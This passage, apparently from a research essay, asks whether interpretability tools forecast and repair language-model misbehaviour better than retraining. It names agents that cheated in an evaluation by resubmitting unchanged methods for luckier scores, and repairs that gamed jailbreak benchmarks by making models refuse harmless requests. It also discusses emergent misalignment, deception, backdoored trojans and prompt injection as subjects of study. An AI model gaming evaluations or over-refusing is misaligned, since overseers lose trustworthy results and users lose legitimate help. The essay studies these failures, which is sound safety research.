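Steering with v strengthens the trait, and steering against v weakens it. Researchers can also monitor how far the activations lie along v. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues found that these vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

A shift measured in the activations after training can help explain the model's new behaviour, but it comes too late to be a forecast. For that, a researcher can compare the training answers with the answers the untrained model would have given to the same prompts:

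forecast shift = average of (activation on training answer − activation on model's own answer) · v / ‖v‖

If the training answers average 5 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answers average 2, the predicted shift is 3. Researchers can rank datasets by this number before training a model on any of them.

This could plausibly work because fine-tuning can have almost the same effect as adding a constant vector to the activations, as *Where is the Mind?* points out. If that vector lies along v, training on the data amounts to steering the model towards the trait. In principle, a developer could add v during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction, and remove it afterwards. It also helps that persona vectors are fairly stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished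 model.

The obvious baseline for a persona vector is a person who reads the training data. That person can spot openly cruel answers without looking at activations, so a persona vector is more useful when harmless-looking data have a bad effect. Insecure code was once a good example, but the effect of training on it, which Betley and colleagues discovered, is now so well known that an informed reader would predict it. A fair test therefore needs datasets whose effects nobody knows yet.

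A forecast can also succeed for an uninteresting reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a model's weights from before fine-tuning to predict how training on insecure code would change a score on each of many test prompts. The researchers trained the model three times on each dataset and measured the score at six points during training. The predicted and actual changes correlated at about 0.79, so the forecast accounted for roughly 62% of the variation between prompts.

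But when the researchers used the forecast for one dataset to predict the effect of another, it did nearly as well. Even the control dataset, in which the code had an educational purpose, raised the score on average. Most of the correlation arose because scores on some prompts shift more easily than others, whatever the training, so the forecast would give a developer little help in choosing between two datasets. Without this check, the correlation of 0.79 would have looked like strong evidence that the forecast could identify harmful data.

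Testing a model after training can also help predict how far a trait will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, then measured how often they did so on others. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, the rate on the training topic often predicted the rates on other topics, and the relationship was linear once they converted the percentages to a suitable scale. For unsafe behaviour, the line was steeper when they trained only the network's earlier layers. This forecast requires a trained model, but a developer could get one from a short trial run. In the insecure-code experiment, the pattern across prompts had fully formed by step 20 of at least 375.

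A persona vector should therefore have to predict the effects of training better than both a careful reader of the data and a short trial run that uses about as much compute. Each method would rank several dozen datasets before the full training, and the organizers would check whether each forecast predicted the effect of its own dataset better than the effects of the others.

### How far the predictions should move each side

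The table applies the odds rule to the prediction half of claim (c), that someone with white-box tools can forecast a leading model's behaviour better than an equally capable person without them. The likelihood ratios are rough judgements based on the reasons given, and none of them comes from the studies.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools added nothing to transcripts in CHIVE | 0.4 | A large test with a fair rival, but on small models that hid nothing, and without interventions |
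| Predictions about CLIP and the string "@@" came true | 1.1 | No rival forecaster, and failed predictions may have gone unreported |
| Attention patterns predicted which rule bracket networks would follow | 1.2 | Behaviour on familiar strings gave little away, but the networks were tiny |
| Activation-based estimates of rare tokens beat plain sampling | 1.2 | The models were small, and the ranking against input search depended on the score |
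| ARC's algorithm beat sampling on random networks | 1.1 | The networks had learned nothing |
| Persona vectors predicted shifts from narrow fine-tuning | 1.1 | A trait can be predictable from activations without a detailed understanding of the model |
| The forecast for insecure code worked nearly as well for another dataset | 0.9 | The correlation was high, but little of it was specific to the data |

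CHIVE has the most influence because it is the only test here that compared white-box forecasters with transcript readers on natural behaviour. Its ratio is based on the assumption that tools this limited had about a 38% chance of adding nothing even if the claim is true, and a 95% chance if it is false. The accuracy of Jones and colleagues' black-box forecasts has a ratio close to 1 because no white-box forecaster attempted the same task.

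The ratios multiply to about 0.7, which moves the optimist from 80% to 73% and the skeptic from 20% to 15%. This calculation treats the results as independent, but the successes may share a bias because researchers are more likely to publish predictions that come true.

A sealed forecast of a rare, triggered behaviour in a large trained model could move both sides further. Suppose white-box forecasters have a 30% chance of beating both input search and extrapolation if the claim is true, and a 4% chance if it is false. A win would have a likelihood ratio of 7.5 and raise the skeptic's credence in the claim from 20% to 65%. Today's tools would probably lose even if the claim is true, so a loss would have a ratio of about 0.73 and lower the optimist's credence only from 80% to 74%.

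## Designing a repair contest against blind retraining

The other half of claim (c) is that someone who knows the mechanism behind a bad behaviour can repair it better than someone who doesn't. If a team correctly identifies which part of a model causes the behaviour, changing that part should stop the behaviour even in situations nobody has tested, and leave the model's other abilities intact. Developers without a diagnosis usually rely on blind retraining, which is training the model on good answers to the inputs it got wrong. A repair contest gives both approaches the same model and resources, then compares the repaired models.

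### The case for judging interpretability by repairs

Stephen Casper, whose group ran the trojan-finding contest described earlier, thinks researchers should judge interpretability by its engineering results. In the twelve posts of *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, he asks why a field with so many papers hasn't produced more tools that help with real problems.

*EIS II* contains a parable that works as a small repair contest. It is based on a real incident in 2015, when Google's image software often labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, a brilliant mechanistic researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to be involved and publishes five kinds of evidence for her explanation. Someone edits the model as the explanation suggests, and it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data include very few images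 of Black people. The developers add more of these images and retrain the model, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

Casper invented the outcome, so the parable can't show which approach usually wins. He uses it to argue that nobody should grade different kinds of solution "on different curves". One commenter replied that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars at almost everything but were worth treating gently until they improved. This is a fair argument for funding immature tools, but a developer with a faulty model still has to choose the repair that works.

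Samuel Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, makes a related proposal in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. He wants researchers to use interpretability to beat other methods "in a fair fight" on a goal defined without reference to interpretability, such as making a model more honest. If the interpretability method uses a set of honesty data, researchers should compare it with fine-tuning on the same data and with telling the model to be honest. In a "no holds barred" contest, the other methods could also use newly collected data. Marks thinks a fair fight is usually enough to show that an insight is real, but a developer deciding which method to pay for needs the "no holds barred" contest.

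Marks also expects retraining to win many of these contests. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he argues that standard training is very good at fixing behaviour that people can easily provoke and recognize, such as sycophancy. He sees more hope for interpretability when developers can't collect the right data or can't tell good answers from bad ones.

Marks's example in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* is a classifier that has to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so it mostly learns to recognize gender. His team matched the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data by switching off features related to gender and retraining the last step, without using labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. But Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words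 from the training data works about as well. He concludes that researchers have to beat the best rival method, even if they hadn't heard of it.

### Running the contest

1. The organizers choose a target model with a bad behaviour, which may be a planted flaw. They collect many kinds of trigger and divide them into two groups. All the teams receive examples from one group, the known failures. Nobody working on a repair sees the other group, the held-out triggers.
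2. The mechanistic team studies the model's internals and seals a written diagnosis. It names the component responsible and predicts what changing it will do.
3. The organizers end up with four versions of the model, which are the arms of the contest:
   - In the mechanistic arm, the team changes the component it named, for instance by editing its weights or removing a direction from its activations.
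   - In the retraining arm, another team trains the model on good answers to the known failures, along with ordinary data that help it keep its other abilities.
   - In the sham arm, someone applies the same kind of fix as the mechanistic team to a wrongly chosen component.
   - In the last arm, nobody repairs the model.
4. An evaluator who doesn't know which version is which scores all four.
5. The organizers train every version further on the same unrelated data, and the evaluator scores them again.

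The mechanistic team's budget has to include its work on the diagnosis. If that takes 60 hours, the retraining team should get another 60 hours, which it could spend writing more varied examples. Both teams should also get the same number of trial scores, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a repair works.

The nearest recent precedent is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents had to write it up before seeing any results. A separate evaluator scored the trained models, partly on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted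 an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. These rules would suit a repair contest well, but the study had no arms to test whether diagnosing the model's internals helps.

Rerunning the unrepaired model prevents a large error. Suppose a model misbehaves 40% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. If the organizers run every prompt once and keep the 400 or so on which the model failed, the failure rate on those prompts is 100%, and it will fall to about 40% on the next run even without a repair. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes repairs to a support chatbot for supercomputer users, avoids this mistake by running the unchanged system again.

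### Why the sham arm matters

The mechanistic fix could work even if the diagnosis is wrong, because the same kind of change might have worked almost anywhere in the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at a suspected location doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best one to edit.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines an existing method for making a language model more truthful. The method uses probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then adds a fixed vector to each head's activations. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the heads picked by the probes did far better. This looked like strong evidence that the probes had found where the model represents truthfulness.

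They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edits worked about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but they often worked just as well at the random heads. When the researchers tried editing 24 heads one at a time, editing a single head was enough in five cases, and the probes had not rated any of those five heads highly.

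The organizers have to tune the sham fix as thoroughly as the real one. The original comparison may have favoured the chosen heads because it used the same activation data to pick the heads and calculate the vectors. A trained edit is also close to ordinary retraining confined to a few components, so its success alone is very weak evidence for the diagnosis.

The sham component should match the diagnosed one in type and size and come from a similar layer. Someone outside the mechanistic team should pick it at random, and preferably pick several. A worthless diagnosis has a 50% chance of beating one sham, so if the organizers record only which did better, the likelihood ratio of a win can't exceed 2. A worthless diagnosis has only a 5% chance of beating all 19 of 19 shams, which raises the limit to 20.

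*AskALCF* tested one of its repairs against a placebo. The diagnosis was that the chatbot lacked a certain page of information. Supplying that page raised its score for using the relevant facts from 0.070 to 0.202, while supplying an unrelated page of the same size gave a score of 0.060. *AskALCF* had no placebo for another repair, which changed the chatbot's instructions, and it acknowledges that any change to the instructions might have produced the improvement.

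### What to measure

The evaluator needs five measurements:

- How often the bad behaviour occurs on new prompts that contain the known triggers.
- How often it occurs with the held-out triggers. These should differ in kind from the known ones, since a reworded version of a training example is too easy.
- How much the repair damaged other abilities.
- How often the behaviour occurs after further training, because developers keep training their models and a repair that soon wears off is of little use.
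- What the repair cost in working hours and computing power, including the diagnosis.

Damage is easy to underestimate. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval on any of three ability tests fell entirely below the original model's. This rule is sensible, but it can miss a real loss because short tests have wide intervals.

The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition of 2022 added a measure that deserves wider use, the repaired network's accuracy on inputs that contain the trigger. According to IEEE Computer Society's *A Competition to Strengthen AI Security* (2023), the organizers scored 1,706 submissions from 44 teams on this measure, on accuracy on clean inputs, and on how often the trigger still produced the attacker's answer. A network that answers at random whenever the trigger is present would do well on the last measure even though it hasn't been repaired.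 The organizers found that many standard techniques overcorrected in ways that earlier tests had missed. They scored only the repairs, so the competition can't show whether understanding the trojan helped anyone remove it.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are made up. Before any repair, the model misbehaves on 40% of prompts that contain a trigger.

| Measure | No repair | Blind retraining | Mechanistic fix | Sham fix | Conclusion from this row alone |
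|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour, known triggers | 40% | 2% | 5% | 30% | Retraining works better |
| Bad behaviour, held-out triggers | 40% | 15% | 6% | 31% | The mechanistic fix works better |
| Held-out triggers after further training | 40% | 18% | 12% | 32% | The mechanistic fix still works better |
| Points lost on ability tests | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Retraining does less damage |
| Hours of work | 0 | 40 | 100 | 40 | Retraining is cheaper |

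On held-out triggers, the mechanistic fix reduced bad behaviour by 34 points and the sham reduced it by 9, so choosing the right component accounts for about 25 of the 34 points. If the sham had brought the rate down to 7%, the mechanistic team would still have beaten retraining, but because of the type of edit rather than the diagnosis.

The sham also shows that a small gap between known and held-out triggers isn't a sign of understanding, because the gap is one point for both the sham and the mechanistic fix. An edit that affects every input can weaken a behaviour about equally everywhere, even if nobody knows why the behaviour occurs.

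The better repair depends on what the model will encounter. If h is the share of triggers in real use that resemble the held-out ones, the expected rates of bad behaviour are

retraining: 2% × (1 − h) + 15% × h

mechanistic fix: 5% × (1 − h) + 6% × h

The two are equal at h = 25%. A developer who expects fewer surprises than that should retrain, even ignoring the extra damage and cost of the mechanistic fix.

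With the formula used earlier for audits, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 15% takes about 180 held-out prompts per arm. Detecting the difference between 2% and 5% takes about 580 prompts with known triggers. Both figures assume the prompts contain many different triggers.

The table below applies the odds rule to the repair half of claim (c). The probabilities are illustrative judgements about one contest on one flaw, scored on held-out triggers.

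| Mechanistic fix | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Optimist, from 80% | Skeptic, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats retraining and the shams | 45% | 9% | 5 | 95% | 56% |
| Beats only the shams | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 75% | 16% |
| Beats only retraining | 10% | 16% | 0.63 | 71% | 14% |
| Beats neither | 15% | 35% | 0.43 | 63% | 10% |

The invented result belongs in the top row. A fix that beats only the shams counts slightly against the claim, because the diagnosis was probably right but didn't produce a better repair.

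### How the contest can mislead

A fix may suppress the symptom and leave the fault in place. A commenter on *EIS II* notes that Google's solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop its software from labelling anything a gorilla. That fix would have scored perfectly on the known failures. The evaluator should include some inputs for which the suppressed answer is correct, such as photographs of gorillas, and should not count a language model's refusal to answer as a repair.

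The mechanistic fix may also win because it was compared with a weak alternative. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026), one language model chose edits to the damaged weights of another. With these edits, one of the damaged models completed 65.62% of its test items correctly, compared with 0% after a black-box search with the same budget. But a fixed edit, which required no choosing, reached 66.15%, so the gain over black-box search doesn't show that the choice of edits mattered.

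Blind retraining is especially easy to handicap, since it may fail simply because the team had too few examples. Organizers can now set up a strong retraining arm fairly easily. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, released an AI agent that automates safety fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' best methods beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven failures where they could compare the two, although the researchers had no chance to refine their ideas.

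Neither team should choose the test cases, because the mechanistic team would tend to pick triggers that activate its component and the retraining team would tend to pick ones that resemble its training data. Even neutral test cases are no longer a fair test of a repair if someone used them to select it. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to decide which methods to examine further, so they tested those methods again with Petri, which had played no part in the choice.

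Some diagnoses sound mechanistic but only restate the behaviour. An example is "The model flatters users because its flattery direction is active." That direction is a persona vector, which researchers can extract and remove without knowing what causes the flattery. The sealed diagnosis should therefore make a claim that nobody could get from the outputs alone, and the organizers should test that claim separately from the repair. *EvalRx* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In one of its cases, a repair improved results although one proposed cause had been refuted and two remained uncertain, so the paper labels the repair "empirical" and leaves the mechanism unresolved.

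The mechanistic team may also use its diagnosis to choose training data, and the better data could then explain its win. *LegendBench* (2026), which tests how well models read chart legends, used a model's behaviour alone to identify the steps at which the model failed. Concentrating the training examples on those steps produced larger gains than choosing examples at random with the same training budget. If the mechanistic team retrains the model on selected data, the organizers need another arm in which people who have studied only the model's outputs select the same amount of data.

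The contest can also be unfair to a team with a correct diagnosis, because backup components may compensate for the one the team disables. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a suspected backup contributes by disabling the main components twice, once with the backup free to respond and once with it frozen, and comparing the model's performance in the two cases. A mechanistic team should be allowed to run such checks and name the backups in its diagnosis.

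A correct diagnosis may not lead to a better repair. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* distinguishes two ways to judge research, by how well it helps us understand a model and by how much it improves a chosen measure, and warns that researchers who try to use both tend to end up using only the second. Losing a repair contest is therefore much stronger evidence that a diagnosis wasn't useful for the repair than that it was false.

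## What repair experiments have shown

Researchers have run many parts of the repair contest, but apparently nobody has run all of it. Some studies compared a diagnosed component with other components, but not with retraining. The largest study of retraining had no separate team diagnosing the models' internals. Together, these studies give a rough idea of how strong each approach is.

### Editing a fact where it seems to be stored

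The oldest of these disputes is about facts stored in models. Suppose a researcher wants a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The researcher first uses a method called causal tracing to look for the layer that stores the tower's location. They scramble the part of the prompt that names the tower, so the model stops answering "Paris", then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Paris" back, the fact seems to be stored there, and the researcher edits that layer's weights.

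For years, researchers treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place in the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* cites 14 projects that checked a location or direction this way. In one, researchers identified "knowledge neurons" for particular facts and tested them by turning them up or down.

Peter Hase and his colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing weights in layers far from where tracing had located it. In one version of the task, the tracing results had some relation to how well the edits worked, but the choice of layer predicted success far better. In the contest's terms, the other layers were the sham arm, and editing the diagnosed layers did not reliably work better.

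An optimist can answer that causal tracing finds where information passes through the network, whereas an edit works best where later parts of the network will use the result. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding of this kind, that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat such findings like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. If this finding holds up, Hase's result is evidence against one way of choosing where to edit, but much weaker evidence against diagnosis in general.

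SHIFT, which Samuel Marks and his colleagues published in 2024, did better against a sham repair. It is the method behind the earlier example of a classifier that confused profession with gender. A person inspects the SAE features that most influence the classifier and deletes those they judge irrelevant to the task. Deleting randomly chosen features instead left the classifier about as biased as before, so the person's judgement mattered. But SHIFT did only as well as deleting the gendered words from the training data.

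### Repairing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code, has become a standard test case for repairs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability group, lists stopping it "without changing training data" as an example of a proxy task.

OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause by comparing models' SAE features before and after the narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the training activates features for "misaligned personas". One of them, a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Steering towards it made misbehaviour more common, and steering away made it less common. The researchers also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning and in models without safety training, so the problem isn't specific to imitating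 bad code.

The toxic persona feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before sampled answers showed any. These early predictions are evidence for claim (b), that internals reveal flaws behavioural testing misses, although a larger sample of answers might have revealed the same problem.

The study also showed that a developer can easily repair these models without knowing about the feature. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples reversed the misalignment, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. The researchers call this emergent re-alignment. Retraining is therefore a very easy alternative to a mechanistic fix for emergent misalignment, and if the two work equally well, a developer should choose retraining because it doesn't require an SAE.

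Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent the damage in the first place. The researchers identify directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, then remove them throughout the narrow training. If d is such a direction, with length 1, each activation a becomes

a − (a · d) d

For example, removing the direction d = (1, 0) from a = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The model has to learn its new task without using that direction. Misaligned answers became about ten times rarer, and the model still learned the task as well as before.

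This is probably the most impressive mechanistic repair so far, and it requires someone to interpret the directions before choosing which to remove. But removing any set of directions limits what a model can learn, so some of the benefit could come from that limit rather than from the choice of directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calls a random control of the same size "mandatory" for this kind of experiment, and includes one both when adding its persona directions and when removing them. Its researchers also extracted the directions before any misaligned model existed, so the directions are less likely to describe only damage that the training had already done.

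Concept ablation is also meant for developers who can't change the training data. Developers who can add a few hundred good examples afterwards have a simpler option, and they would need to see the two methods compared on held-out triggers before choosing ablation.

Later work confirms that persona features control the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared features in four open-weight models before and after narrow training. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time, or reduce a misaligned model's rate of misbehaviour almost to its level before the narrow training. A little ordinary training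 repairs these models about as completely as steering does.

### How strong retraining can be

The study by Chen and colleagues, which supplied some of the rules for the repair contest, provides the best evidence of what retraining can do. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion weights) and shared their results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

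The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to the maximum score of 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved got zero.

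For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The best method closed 82% of the headroom on deception but only 26% on sycophancy. In audits by Petri, which rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, the chosen method lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection (following instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). For deception, the average fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

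These repairs depended on having several kinds of known failure to train against. When one team of agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom. On the two related benchmarks that the team wasn't using, the same method closed 2.0% of the headroom on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The researchers repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks, using one team of eight agents for each. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't used was within 0.03 of zero.

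This gives a mechanistic team its clearest chance to show an advantage. If blind retraining on one benchmark reliably fails on related ones, organizers could give both teams only that benchmark and test their repairs on the others. A team that correctly diagnosed the common cause should then do better. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmark would produce a repair that generalizes, so a method that could predict this from the model's internals would be useful in itself.

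Retraining also tends to suppress symptoms when nobody checks for this. Teams working on a single jailbreak benchmark could score well by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusals had closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for accepted methods. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

For each of the ten failures, the best method also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten methods still passed the ability check because, with 200 to 300 questions per test, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A developer might reasonably decide that fixing a failure isn't worth a 10-point loss.

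### Whether the winning methods used internals

The best method for reducing sycophancy in a two-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on activation steering. It pushed a copy of the model away from a "sycophantic" direction, then trained the original to match the less biased copy's word probabilities, so the repaired model didn't need steering afterwards.

To find out which parts of such a method mattered, Chen and colleagues restarted the search with fewer options:

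| What the agents could use | Best headroom closed on sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
| Imitation of good answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitation and matching an unsteered copy, with any data they could build | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from matching the copy's probabilities, which requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations. Steering may account for much of the remaining 7.7 points, but the unrestricted agents could also use preference optimization, reinforcement learning and weight merging. Each row is also a single search. In a related experiment, differences of 6 to 9 points between searches were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same search.

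There was also no sham arm that repeated the winning method with a random direction in place of the sycophantic one, so the result doesn't show that the teacher was better because the direction was right. Even a correct direction would be a diagnosis that only restates the behaviour.

The winning deception method did not read activations. It trained the model on pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. Knowledge of internals did influence which layers the agent trained. Earlier research had located factual recall in a model's MLP layers, so the agent changed only the attention layers, hoping to leave the facts intact. That is a sensible use of a mechanistic finding, but the agent's proposal did not compare this approach with training the MLP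 layers as well.

The best human idea for fixing deception came closer to repair by diagnosis. The researcher behind it argued that the model encodes the truth but that pressure from the user keeps it out of the model's answers. As evidence, the researcher cited an experiment in which transplanting activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. The researcher proposed training the model to answer pressured questions as it answers neutral ones.

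The winning agent used the same core mechanism without citing that experiment. It relied on behavioural evidence that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally but changes its answer under pressure. The activations supported the diagnosis, but a careful reader could also reach it from the outputs.

Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 24% used activation steering. The methods against jailbreaks combined ordinary safety training with edits to the direction that controls refusal. Optimists can fairly say that these figures understate what methods using model internals could contribute, because the agents mostly followed the dominant published approach to each failure. When the researchers approved only unusual methods for power seeking, the new winner did much better in Petri's audits than the original one, so the agents' first preferences were evidently not always the best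 available. However, the same rule produced a worse result for sycophancy.

The most practical result came from an experiment that didn't use the model's internals. Chen and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agent could repair the model only by creating training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had used about 2,400 examples to raise the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, so it doesn't mean that the repaired model was nearly as safe overall.

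In the contest's terms, this study had a strong retraining arm, an unrepaired model and held-out tests, but no sham arm. The researchers also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Repairs that began with an investigation

Developers also repair models after something has gone wrong in use. Lindsey gives as examples Anthropic's investigations of recent cybersecurity incidents and of an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. He says the key question in such cases is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which contextual factors drove its decisions.

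Only the first of these clearly requires access to internals. Investigators can often identify contextual factors by changing the context and running the model again, as the CHIVE agents did. After explaining an incident, the developer still has to change the training and show that the new model behaves better than one that received the obvious retraining.

The two repairs described earlier don't show that studying the models' internals was necessary. NLAs helped explain Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, but the cause could have been guessed from the behaviour alone, and OpenAI apparently corrected GPT-4o's sycophancy without studying its internals. The repairs don't show that internals are useless either, since a good hypothesis can save days of searching, but nobody has measured how much time this saves.

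Vetter and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. They matched the features that caused emergent misalignment to one million web documents from the pretraining data, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. A developer could train one small model without the documents the features point to, and another without documents a careful reader picks. If the first model proved harder to misalign than the second, the features would have improved the repair, even though the repair changed only the data.

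### How far the repairs should move each side

The table below applies the odds rule to the repair half of claim (c), that knowing the mechanism leads to better repairs. The likelihood ratios are illustrative judgements and don't come from the studies.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edits often worked as well away from the diagnosed place, both for facts and in Wang and Veitch's study of truthfulness | 0.7 | The shams kept up, but both studies tested particular ways of choosing a place |
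| SHIFT removed a gender cue and beat random deletions | 0.9 | The diagnosis was right, but deleting words from the data worked about as well |
| Persona features controlled emergent misalignment, but a few hundred good examples reversed it | 0.9 | Both sides should have expected retraining to do well on a failure that is easy to recognize |
| Concept ablation made misaligned answers about ten times rarer | 1.4 | The effect was large and the training data stayed the same, but cheap retraining afterwards is a strong rival |
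| Automated researchers reduced all ten failures, mostly without internals | 0.8 | The agents were free to use internals and usually didn't, though they tended to follow the existing literature |
| Developers traced unwanted behaviour to its cause | 1 | Data analysis did most of the work, and nobody compared it with an investigation that used internals |

The 0.7 in the first row comes from assuming that such results had a 56% chance if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The 0.8 for the automated researchers comes from assuming 60% and 75%. Someone who thinks the agents ignored internals only out of habit should use a number closer to 1.

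The ratios multiply to about 0.64, which moves the optimist from 80% to 72% and the skeptic from 20% to 14%. These figures apply best to failures that people can already provoke and measure, where Marks expected retraining to do better anyway. Chen and colleagues point out that a rare or unknown failure has no benchmark for an automated researcher to improve on. A mechanistic team might still have something to work with, but it would first have to find the failure.

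## Scoring an explanation by putting it in the network's place

Audits, forecasts and repairs test whether an explanation is useful, but a useful explanation may cover only a small part of the network. To test claim (a), that researchers can reverse-engineer a network almost completely, we also need to measure how much of the network the explanation covers. The substitution test does this. Researchers replace part of the network with the computation their explanation attributes to it, run the altered network, and measure how much performance it loses.

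### How the test works

1. The researchers write their explanation in a form that a computer can run. If they think a neuron detects French, they might write a program that outputs a high number on French words and zero on everything else.
2. They run the original network on text that nobody used to develop the explanation, and record its loss.
3. They ablate the component, which means removing the information it carries, for instance by setting its activations to zero. They record the loss again.
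4. They put the explanation's output in place of the component's activations and record the loss a third time.

The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 is what a model would get by always giving the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 8.0 corresponds to about 0.03%. The usual score is the share of the damage from ablation that the explanation undoes:

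loss recovered = (ablated loss − substituted loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

If the original loss is 2.0, the ablated loss 8.0 and the substituted loss 2.3, the explanation recovers (8.0 − 2.3)/(8.0 − 2.0) = 95%.

That number depends on how the researchers ablate the component. If they had set its activations to their average instead of zero, the ablated loss might have been only 3.5, and the same explanation would have recovered 80%. The two sides therefore have to agree on the ablation method beforehand. They should also check the formula, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a score under this name that gives the share lost, which would be 5% with zero ablation.

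The choice of substitute also matters. An SAE computes its substitute from the real activation, so a good score shows that its features preserve the information the network needs, even if nobody knows what the features mean. Testing whether people understand the component requires a stricter version, in which a person or a language model predicts each feature's strength from its written description and researchers feed those predictions into the network.

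### What a score of 95% is worth

The share of loss recovered is hard to interpret because the ablated network used as the baseline performs so badly. A more demanding measure is how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the substitute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 with an SAE inserted performs like a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

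Suppose that loss falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.05. The substitute then matches a model trained with this share of the original's compute:

share of compute = (original loss / substituted loss)^(1/0.05)

With losses of 2.0 and 2.3, that is (2.0/2.3)²⁰, or about 6%.

| Loss after substitution | Loss recovered | Compute of an equally good ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
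| 2.6 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 2.3 | 95% | 6% |
| 2.06 | 99% | 55% |
| 2.006 | 99.9% | 94% |

The last column shows why the skeptics of 2023 wanted explanations to recover around 99%.

The exponent of 0.05 is an assumption. With 0.04, the 6% in the table would become 3%, and with 0.07 it would become 14%. Researchers with the budget can avoid the assumption by training several smaller models of the same type and finding the one whose loss equals the substitute's. Even at equal loss, the substitute might keep a skill that the smaller model never learned and make mistakes that the smaller model wouldn't.

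Two other scores compare the substitute's predictions directly with the original's. Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both consider the same token most likely. It is easy to understand, but if the original gives a token 95% and the substitute gives it 51%, they still agree. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL divergence = Σ p(w) × log [p(w)/q(w)]

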